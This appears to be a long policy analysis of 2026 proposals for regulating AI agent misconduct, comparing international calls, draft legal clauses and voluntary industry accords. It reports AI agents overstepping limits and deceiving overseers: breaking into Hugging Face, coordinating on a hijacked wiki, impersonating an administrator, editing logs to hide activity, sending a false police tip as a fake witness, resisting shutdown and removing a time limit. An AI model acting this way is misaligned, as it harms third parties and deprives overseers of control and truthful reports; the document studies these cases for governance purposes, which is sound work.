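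Reuters also reported that the researchers wanted independent oversight of advanced models and considered voluntary industry commitments inadequate. Neither point is among the three recommendations, though both are consistent with them. In September, six American companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that had no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Reuters, the researchers want companies to tighten containment immediately while governments work towards a more formal oversight regime. It is unclear whether the new body would provide that oversight. A body that only records what companies send it depends on their honesty and on how thoroughly they have looked for problems, whereas independent oversight would require access to their tests.

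Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested a similar body shortly before the letter appeared. According to BetaKit, his international "technology stability board" would regulate testing, model evaluation and model release, and would include ways of reporting incidents. His proposal is broader than the scientists' because it covers model release. If the board had real authority over releases, it could keep a model off the market, whereas the scientists' body would deal mainly with how companies contain models and what they report when containment fails.

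The board's legal powers are undefined. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities and sets standards that take effect only when those authorities adopt them. If Solomon has a similar arrangement in mind, the new board would work through national regulators and would not give orders to companies itself. BetaKit suggested that the scientists' solution "may already be in the works", but that seems overstated because the board is still an idea that one minister has floated.

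### Guterres's framework and the UN panel

At the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report from the UN's own news service, also quotes him asking states to "begin discussions" on the framework, a weaker request that governments could satisfy by holding a meeting.

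The framework Guterres calls for would include shared safety measures, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards. It would also support countries that lack the means to implement these measures. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) so that countries can learn from one another instead of each facing the same danger alone.

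The next day, Guterres told the UN Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. Regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft or refuse to license a drug, but Guterres did not ask for equivalent powers over AI models. In the same speech, he repeated his call for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" covering lethal autonomous weapons, so he probably chose the looser word "framework" for other AI risks deliberately. States might agree to a framework more readily than to a treaty, but a framework could also impose no obligations.

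The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, was blunter. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should bear the cost when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether the government needed a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, allAfrica reported, and said that the power to end access had to be a condition of the sale. Barbados is home to none of the leading developers, but their agents can reach its banks and hotels. The summit's formal outcome was a much milder call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua.

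The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not asked for new rules, though people who want them often cite it. The panel says its mandate is to produce reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". These reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate forum where governments discuss what to do. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings.

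The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face break-in keeps to this mandate. It reviews options used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but makes no recommendations. One member, Qinghua Lu, went a little further in the panel's press release, saying that such practices might not be enough for more capable agents and that "we" needed to develop new ones. Both co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, signed the Red Lines call, and Bengio also signed the scientists' letter. Their signatures are evidence of what they want, but the panel's findings don't call for a treaty.

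### How the proposals compare

In the table, a dash means only that the account above includes no demand on that point.

| Proposal | Systems covered | Conduct covered | Reporting | Outside scrutiny | Enforcing body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | AI in general | Uses and behaviour that pose unacceptable risks | — | Standards that allow verification | Left to treaty negotiations | Political agreement by the end of 2026; no date for a treaty |
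| Researchers, after the March 2026 study | AI models | Scheming | — | International monitoring | — | — |
| Türk, 14 September 2026 | Frontier AI | — | — | — | — | "Urgent" action |
| UNCTAD, 2026 | — | — | Mandatory | — | — | — |
| Solomon, autumn 2026 | AI models | Testing, evaluation and release | Part of the board's role | Regulation of testing and evaluation | A "technology stability board", powers undefined | — |
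| Scientists' letter, 13 October 2026 | Cyber-capable models, mainly in development and testing | Containment failures | Compulsory, and eventually public | Independent oversight, according to Reuters | An international body with no stated power to punish | Containment immediately; no date for the body |
| Guterres, 23 November 2026 | Advanced AI models | AI risks in general | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | Independent evaluation and oversight | Left open | Within a year |

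Two of the seven calls clearly require binding law. The Red Lines signatories want their process to end in a treaty, and UNCTAD wants a legal duty to report. The scientists' reporting scheme would also need a law to work as they describe it, but they have not asked any particular authority to pass one. Solomon's board could be a regulator or a discussion group, and Guterres's framework could be a treaty or a declaration.

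The proposals that seek the most legal force tend to be the least precise about conduct. A company could begin to follow the scientists' advice by disconnecting certain computers, but it would find it much harder to comply with a red line that governments have yet to define. A workable rule would probably need both the scientists' specific instructions and the legal force of something like the treaty.

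The proposals also give little attention to ordinary agents in everyday use. Türk and Guterres are concerned with the most advanced models, and the scientists with models that can hack. If an AI travel agent built on an older model flooded a small hotel with false reservations, most of these proposals would offer the hotel little help. Mottley's demand that the company pay comes closest, although she was talking about a bank and a hacking attack.

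### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments will almost certainly miss the Red Lines deadline. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and in late November the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to begin discussions. An AFP report in The Express Tribune said that international regulation looked like "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for the lead in AI, and that American regulators were unlikely to step in.

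The closest thing to an agreement is the Paris Call for AI Security. French president Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 11 AI leaders and 18 heads of state and government had signed it, according to allAfrica, a small fraction of the UN's 193 member states. Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to sell in a country's market, which implies that they do not have to now.

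Missing the deadline would not rule out a treaty, since the signatories never set a date for one. But even if governments produced Guterres's framework by November 2027, it might not contain red lines. Under a risk-management framework, companies are typically expected to test their models, disclose problems and take precautions, and a company can do all of that and still release a system that the Red Lines signatories would ban. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to press governments on this. When he made his call, the UN had not yet chosen his successor.

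## Which behaviour should count as misconduct

An AI agent commits misconduct when it violates its instructions, the law or the rights of a third party. This definition does not assume that the agent has a mind, but it is too broad for a binding rule because it covers both an agent that books the wrong hotel and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A legislator would need narrower wording and would also have to decide whether the rule applies before a product goes on sale.

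### One flood of bookings, four causes

Suppose an AI agent makes 400 false reservations at a small hotel in Kyoto overnight. The hotel suffers the same loss whatever the cause, and it probably can't identify the cause from its own records. But the right duty depends on the cause, because the cause determines who could have prevented the false reservations.

The agent may have made a mistake, perhaps because the hotel's website was slow to confirm and the agent treated each booking as a failure and tried again. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which classifies the harm that agents do, describes a similar case in which a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends another company's service millions of queries an hour and slows it down for everyone else. The deployer should have a duty of ordinary care, which means testing the agent, capping the number of attempts and making actions reversible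 where possible.

If a rival hotelier ordered the flood, this is misuse, and in most countries the law on fraud or computer sabotage already applies to the hotelier. A new rule could also require the deployer to refuse obvious requests of this kind and close the accounts of people who make them.

An outsider may have hijacked the agent by hiding an instruction in a web page it read, a technique known as prompt injection. The user, who wanted one room, is then a victim too. In this case, the deployer should have a security duty to stop text on web pages from working as a command and to limit what a hijacked agent could do.

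A capable agent may also have broken a limit. For example, a deployer might allow one reservation per customer, and the agent might invent 400 customers so that it can hold rooms while it looks for a better price. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes a research assistant that tried to remove a strict time limit by rewriting the code. Clearer instructions would not have helped much in either case. The deployer needs monitoring and a way to stop the agent, and the developer needs to find out whether other agents running on the same model do the same thing.

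Real cases don't always fit one category. The intrusions by Anthropic's models began with a human mistake: Claude was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. But one model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). At another point in its run, the same model noted that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

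A rule should therefore require the deployer to stop the agent and keep its logs before the cause is known. It should also require deployers to word limits as prohibitions. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence only describes the test environment, so an agent that finds it has access and uses it has not clearly broken an order.

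### Three ways to write the rule

A legislator could define misconduct by its results, by a list of forbidden acts or by the limits of the agent's authority. The sample clauses below only define misconduct. Other provisions would have to establish who must prevent it and who must pay.

A clause based on harm might read:

An AI agent's conduct is misconduct if it causes injury, financial loss, data loss or service interruption to anyone who did not agree to that risk.

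With this wording, nobody has to predict what agents will do. The hotel could rely on it even if no one had foreseen false reservations, and could prove its loss from its own accounts.

The harm clause does not cover failed attempts. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a UK AISI test in which an agent running on an Anthropic model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it. A rule based on harm would treat that outcome as a success, although it depended on one alert volunteer.

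The clause also covers some losses that are partly the user's responsibility. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the Antigravity user who lost a whole drive admitted he was partly to blame for trusting the agent so much. Lawyers could argue at length over whether he had agreed to the risk.

A list of forbidden acts would avoid that argument:

> An AI agent's conduct is misconduct if the agent, without permission from someone entitled to give it:
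>
> (a) gains access to a computer system or to data;
>
> (b) gives an overseer a false account of its actions;
>
> (c) alters or deletes a record of its actions;
>
> (d) continues after an authorised person has told it to stop, or disables the means of stopping it; or
>
> (e) presents itself as a human being or as another person.

AI systems have already committed each of these acts. The agents at OpenAI gained access to Hugging Face's systems, and some of them tested ways to make a transcript show a command they had not run. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts that when someone publicly challenged the code in the UK AISI test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The article also describes how OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board after taking it over, and created an account that imitated its administrator's username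 by replacing a Latin "e" with an almost identical Cyrillic letter. The UN panel's first report, published in July, found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the news outlet Rudaw.

The list covers attempts that cause no loss, provided the agent has completed one of the listed acts, which an investigator can usually check in the logs. However, it covers only acts its drafters thought of. Some items also need exceptions. For example, an agent that enters a woman's name in a booking form at her request is presenting itself as another person. The words "without permission" exempt this case. They also exempt a security company that has hired an agent to break into its own network.

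The remaining option looks at what the agent had authority to do:

> An AI agent's conduct is misconduct if it goes beyond what the agent's deployer and user have authorised, expressly or by clear implication.

The idea that an agent can exceed its authority without breaking an express order comes from the law on human agents, such as brokers and employees. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent sent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu has raised egg prices. The instruction doesn't settle whether the agent should pay the higher price or come back without a staple food, and either choice could be wrong.

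The authority clause works well for the user, who knows what she asked for. It covers the research assistant's attempt to remove its time limit, even though the attempt may have harmed no one. It works poorly for third parties such as the hotel, which cannot see the instructions and never agreed to them. It also gives deployers a reason to write vague or broad permissions, since an agent allowed to do almost anything can hardly exceed its authority.

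### Five hard cases

The clauses give different answers in cases where most people would agree that something had gone wrong.

| Case | Harm clause | List of forbidden acts | Authority clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps deleting emails after orders to stop | Yes, if the messages are lost for good | Yes, from the first order to stop | Yes |
| False police tip that a filter marks as spam | Probably not | Yes, as impersonation | Unclear |
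| Thousands of queries to a UN statistics site | No known harm | Only if the agents got past a restriction | Unknown without the instructions |
| Agent obeys an unlawful instruction | Yes, if someone suffers a loss | Only if the act is on the list | No |
| Many agents do harm only together | Yes, but no single agent may have caused it | Often not | Often not |

The deleted emails are the easiest case, but they show why the wording of item (d) matters. If it prohibited only "resisting shutdown", the deployer could reply that the agent had simply failed to process the user's messages. "Continues after an authorised person has told it to stop" covers both resistance and a failure to process the order. The emails that the agent deleted before the first order fall under the authority clause, because the user had given it access to the account.

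Claude's instructions do not settle whether its false police tip was misconduct. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or making a "destructive" submission, but had not forbidden filling in forms. Whether a false tip is "destructive" is debatable. The case is clearer under the list of misconduct, because Claude presented itself as a human witness. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect. The spam filter limited the damage, but Claude had still sent the tip.

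A large total number of scans can mislead. The UN statistics site received about 16,500 over 68 days, but that is roughly 240 a day, which a public website can normally handle, and UNCTAD reported no disruption. The price-monitoring agent in *Who Owns This Agent?* sends millions of queries an hour and does slow the service down. But it commits none of the five forbidden acts if the service is open to everyone, and it stays within its authority if the deployer configured it to query that often, so only the harm clause applies. A legislator could fill this gap by adding a sixth forbidden act: exceeding the site operator's published limit on automated access. The rule would then not depend on how much traffic a particular server can handle.

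An agent that obeys an unlawful instruction has not exceeded the authority its user tried to give it. The authority clause therefore also needs to say that nobody can authorise an agent to do what the law forbids that person to do. Models often refuse such requests already because of their training, but users can sometimes override that training with a prompt called a "jailbreak". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) considers the more ambitious approach of designing agents to follow the law themselves.

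Such a design would also matter when the instruction is lawful but the method is not. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and is shocked when it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The sentence about unlawful authority would settle that case too, since the user could not lawfully have approved the scheme, but it does not settle which country's law applies. Disinformation is a crime in countries such as Greece, according to the same paper, so an agent that spread it to promote a social media account might break the law in one country and not in another.

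Making agents refuse more can also cause harm. simeon_c (2026) argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that”* that guardrails strong enough to withstand determined misuse can make a model over-suspicious of anything near a forbidden subject, and so cause misaligned behaviour. The argument rests on one incident and much speculation about how models respond to training, but the two duties do conflict. A rule can reduce the conflict by requiring an agent that refuses a task to stop and tell the user. An agent that pretended to comply while sabotaging the task would be giving its overseer a false account.

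Groups of agents are the hardest case. According to *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025), developers usually test agents one at a time, but agents that seem safe alone have carried out cyberattacks by dividing the work into innocent-looking parts. If one deployer runs all the agents, a fairly simple solution is to let a regulator assess as a whole the conduct of agents that share a task or exchange information. The regulator would then treat the entire Hugging Face attack as one event, including the contributions of agents that only posted advice on the message board.

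That solution works less well when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose ten hotels in Kyoto each use a pricing agent, and the agents raise prices by reacting to one another, though no hotel told its agent to collude and no agent broke a limit. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) lists price collusion among the unlawful behaviours that can emerge from well-intended systems, and notes that the usual legal categories fit it poorly. Competition authorities are probably better placed to deal with it than a regulator of agent misconduct. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between agents, but acknowledging those risks does not settle which hotel should be held responsible.

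The list of forbidden acts should be the main prohibition, because it is the clearest rule and applies even if nobody has suffered a loss. The harm clause is useful as a backup for conduct that nobody foresaw. The authority clause would work better as a duty on deployers to write down the limits of each agent's authority, since those limits are otherwise open to dispute after the event.

### Whether a rule must prove intent

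Criminal law usually requires proof of what the accused knew or wanted, but regulatory law often does not. A factory, for example, can violate a pollution limit without anyone having meant to. Rules on AI agents can use both approaches, provided they keep the intent of people separate from any supposed intent of the software.

Courts routinely judge a person's intent. If the rival hotelier ordered the false reservations, the order is evidence of intent and should increase the penalty. *A Criminology of Machines* finds responsibility relatively clear when someone designs agents for crime, and much less clear when unlawful conduct emerges from interactions between agents.

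An agent's intent is harder to prove. A month after disclosing its first three intrusions, Anthropic still had not established whether its models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. It was rerunning the models with small changes to the test environment and inspecting their internal states. A regulator in a country without Anthropic's models, logs and specialists could not be expected to do better, so a rule that required proof of intent would rarely apply. Such a rule might also encourage developers to keep poor records, because the records would be the main evidence against them.

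Item (b), a false account to an overseer, is the difficult one on the list. Agents often make mistakes, so the rule should not treat every inaccurate summary as misconduct. Words such as "deceive" or "lie" exclude honest error by referring to a state of mind, but a drafter could instead ask whether the agent's own logs contained the correct information. The rule would then cover an agent that reports that all tests passed when its log shows three failures, but not one that repeats a wrong figure from a website. This test would still catch some cases in which the model garbled its input, so the penalty should depend on how careful the developer and deployer had been.

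Evidence about why an agent acted as it did is still useful for choosing a remedy. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems, while several of the company's public models misbehaved less. If training is part of the cause, a better-written prompt may not be enough. A regulator can order the developer to investigate the training without proving that the agent acted intentionally.

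### The objection to "rogue"

Many critics think the public debate already attributes too much of a mind to software. Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Ahmed quotes, says such language makes control harder. He says Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, proposes "company accidentally miscodes AI tool" as a duller but more accurate description.

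The choice of words has legal consequences. When a human agent exceeds their authority, a court can hold that person liable. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that an AI agent is not an independent legal actor and cannot share the blame. A statute that declared a "rogue agent" guilty would leave the hotel with nobody to sue. The agent's conduct should therefore trigger the rule, but the resulting duties should fall on people and organisations.

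In its brief on the Hugging Face attack, the UN panel says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. Their criticism of the wording is fair, because "willingly" adds an interpretation to what the logs record. Similarly, the panel warns in its press release that training can lead agents to "knowingly violate safety instructions". A statute could refer instead to an agent acting against an instruction in its input, which an investigator can verify by reading the log.

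The critics are less convincing when they suggest that the agents only did what people told them to do. This is partly true of Anthropic's tests, in which people instructed the agents to hack and mistakenly believed the target was isolated. It is not true of the UK AISI test, in which the institute said that the deception appeared "without specific prompting". Tucker and colleagues make a stronger version of the point, that harmful shortcuts follow logically from giving a system a fixed goal and removing the legitimate options. But if they are right, a rule about conduct is still useful, because the same design will produce the same shortcuts elsewhere. Whether the company is the true wrongdoer matters for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't change what happened to the third party.

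A rule can therefore cover everything that worries people who use the word "rogue" without using the word itself. A Techdirt article rejects the word but still reports the imitation of the wiki administrator. Anyone can compare the two usernames and see that one contains a Cyrillic letter, without a theory of what the agents wanted. An essay in Undark (2026) calls for a vocabulary that allows "bounded autonomy without granting personhood". Terms such as "access", "record" and "permission" already come close to this.

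### Testing, internal use and release

A statute governing deployed agents needs to specify when it begins to apply, because leaving "deployed" undefined would likely lead to a long dispute. Technology companies often use the word to mean "released to customers", which would exclude the Hugging Face attack because it happened during a test. But OpenAI had put the agents involved to work and given them tools, which makes it their deployer in the sense that matters for a conduct rule.

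Release to customers is the simplest trigger for the rules, because a product launch has a public date. It would cover the deleted emails and the lost drive, but it would exempt agents before release, when they may be most dangerous. Anthropic says that outside testers and some early partners receive models with reduced safeguards against hacking. It also says that hacking tests are unusually likely to produce this kind of misconduct, because they reward persistence in getting round obstacles and testers run them thousands of times.

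A release trigger also produces odd results when a model has been released but the agent has not. Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been released when Anthropic used it in the test that produced the police tip. Claude Mythos 5 is available to selected partners without cyber safeguards, and whether that counts as release is debatable.

Internal use is a broader trigger. It would cover an agent that writes code for its developer's own staff, and a well-drafted version would include training and testing. But the term poorly describes tests run elsewhere. Anthropic's intrusions took place in an outside partner's test environment, and the company concedes that its earlier security work had missed third-party evaluations "above all". UK AISI is a government body, so its test was neither a release nor a developer's internal use. The trigger could also impose paperwork on a university laboratory whose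 agent runs only on a sealed computer.

Contact with outside systems is the trigger that best matches the harm to third parties. A clause might read:

> This rule applies whenever an AI agent can send data to a computer system whose operator has not agreed to take part, whether the agent is being trained, tested, used internally or offered for sale.

The clause would have applied to Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police, the UN statistics site and the German wiki, whatever the companies called the activity. Its wording is "can send data" rather than "escapes" because a rule triggered by an escape would have missed the UK AISI test. In that test, researchers had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model did not escape from its test environment, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The clause also covers connections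 the developer does not know about, since Anthropic's partner had left one open by mistake.

Almost every useful agent can reach outside systems, so this trigger would cover a very large number of agents. That is tolerable for a short list of forbidden acts, which most agents should never commit, but would be excessive for expensive duties such as an independent audit before each use.

A trigger based on contact with someone else's system also comes too late for containment, because agents can start coordinating on a developer's internal system, as OpenAI's did, before they can reach any other. The duties to isolate agents, monitor them and keep logs should therefore begin when a developer starts training or testing an agent with hacking ability, even if the developer believes the network is closed.

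## Whether voluntary measures are enough

A developer can isolate its agents, monitor them and keep logs without any law requiring it, and several have tightened their precautions since July 2026. But third parties need those precautions to continue even when they become expensive or embarrassing for the company, and companies have kept past promises too inconsistently to be relied on. This is a strong argument for binding rules of some kind, but a weaker one for international rules, because the need for those also depends on what national governments can and will do.

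### The argument in steps

Critics of voluntary measures rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it usually runs like this:

1. An AI agent can harm third parties who have no contract with its developer or deployer.
2. The company pays the full cost of caution and disclosure but only part of the cost of the harm.
3. Promises that nobody can enforce tend to give way under competition.
4. Therefore somebody outside the company must have the power to enforce its duties.

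The conclusion does not specify who that somebody is. It could be a court that awards damages, a state regulator in California or a national agency in Tokyo. The argument supports international rules only with the further premise that national authorities, each acting alone, cannot or will not protect people in other countries. An official who trusts her own country's law can accept everything in the list and still see no need for a treaty.

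### Who pays for the harm

The events of 2026 strongly support the claim about third parties, since neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police had agreed to take part in a test. Businesses usually protect themselves through contracts. A hotel chain that buys a booking agent can bargain for a spending cap, a refund or a copy of the logs, but a small hotel in Kyoto that receives 400 false reservations can't bargain with a company it has never heard of.

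The hotel can still sue, and the police can investigate a computer crime. At the White House in September, President Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. All these agencies mostly act after the damage is done, so they do little to make a company careful unless it expects to pay.

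Suppose a properly isolated test network costs a developer $2 million a year, and that without it there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a break-in that does $50 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so the network is worth building. But if the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, the network saves it only $1 million a year on average, and a company that considered only its own finances would not build it.

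Disclosure creates a similar imbalance. A company that reports an intrusion faces bad publicity and lawsuits, while much of the benefit goes to the victim and to competitors, who learn which fault to look for in their own systems.

Companies probably pay for a growing share of the harm, though how large a share is unclear. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Trump made a similar point in favour of self-policing, telling reporters that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

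That may be true of a catastrophe, but not of a night of false reservations or a police tip that ends up in a spam folder. The gap between private cost and public harm is therefore likely to be widest when losses are modest and fall on people who can't afford to sue.

Stronger liability would narrow it. A developer that expected to pay the full $50 million would build the network without being told to by a regulator. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. But a victim can sue only if it knows whom to sue, and Hugging Face made the July attack public before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Liability works better with some duty to keep records and report, which is itself a binding rule.

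### How companies have kept earlier promises

Older pledges offer the best test of whether companies keep their promises without enforcement. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had made public.

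OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would get no credit. This matters most for the security of model weights, because companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences. Two years after the companies made their promises, an outsider could find evidence for only about half of what they had promised. They may have kept more than that, but a third party can't rely much on a promise that nobody can check.

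Companies disclose even less about agents. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Many of the companies had never promised to publish such results, so the survey is better evidence of what companies do when disclosure is left up to them than of broken pledges.

Neither study shows that competition was the cause. Companies may also fall short because a pledge was vague or nobody was in charge of it. But there is some direct evidence of competitive pressure. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully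 increase the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but the company itself would judge whether it had met them.

Duball also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The report fits the theory well, but one newspaper's account of one company can't show how common such decisions are.

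Some companies have slowed down at considerable cost to themselves, so promises sometimes hold. But the hotel in Kyoto cannot tell in advance which ones will.

### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary commitment now in force is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

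- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This design is common in banking and accounting, and it could have helped in July. A team assigned to test OpenAI's monitoring might have asked why hundreds of agents could post on a shared message board for days before anyone raised an alarm.

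The accord also contains something close to a conduct rule, under which companies should ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It might not cover the Philadelphia police tip, because "unintended" seems to refer to the developer's plans, and Anthropic had meant Claude to use live websites.

A company that breaches the commitments faces no consequences. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who took part in the meeting, called them voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also predicted that the companies would police each other. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but none gained the right to inspect a competitor.

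*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes two computer scientists at the University of Southern California who disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, while Robin Jia doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing". The article also notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. The accord itself allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

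The accord has become more concrete since then. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that in early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Officials from the task force met the six companies on 3 December and gave them until 31 December to appoint external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

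The deadlines are an improvement because anyone can see whether a company has missed one. But Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are still no penalties for missing them.

A company could also meet the deadline by hiring a lenient auditor. Avani Desai calls this a loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones unless there are rules for the trade. Both writers' firms sell audits and would profit from a requirement to use accredited auditors. Their point is still sound, because competition for companies' fees can weaken an audit, just as competition among developers can weaken a safety promise.

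### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the White House text, it has signatories from several countries, though counts of them differ. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026) listed six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Macron gave higher figures in Barbados two weeks later.

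Who did not sign matters more than the exact number of signatories. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that have joined both the accord and the Paris Call. Hugging Face also signed the Paris Call, so the victim of the July break-in and the company responsible for it have signed the same text.

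The commitments vary widely in how firm they are. The clearest is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", so it covers more than products on sale.

Developers will support outside testing by independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already turns evaluators away could continue to do so and argue that it had kept this promise. On incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not have to report anything.

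Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognised that laws should clarify who is accountable for "large-scale damages", including damage that crosses borders. That passage would not help the Kyoto hotel, because its loss is small.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacked force, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The declaration could be strengthened if companies committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This commitment would add most where an authority has endorsed a standard but has no power to impose it, since companies must already comply with binding standards.

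| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) | Nine or ten, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Governments | United States | Nine on the Dutch government's list |
| Outside testing | External auditor, by 31 December | "Where appropriate" |
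| Power to shut a model down | Not among the four layers | Promised, including during training |
| Sharing news of incidents | Not among the four layers | Encouraged |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

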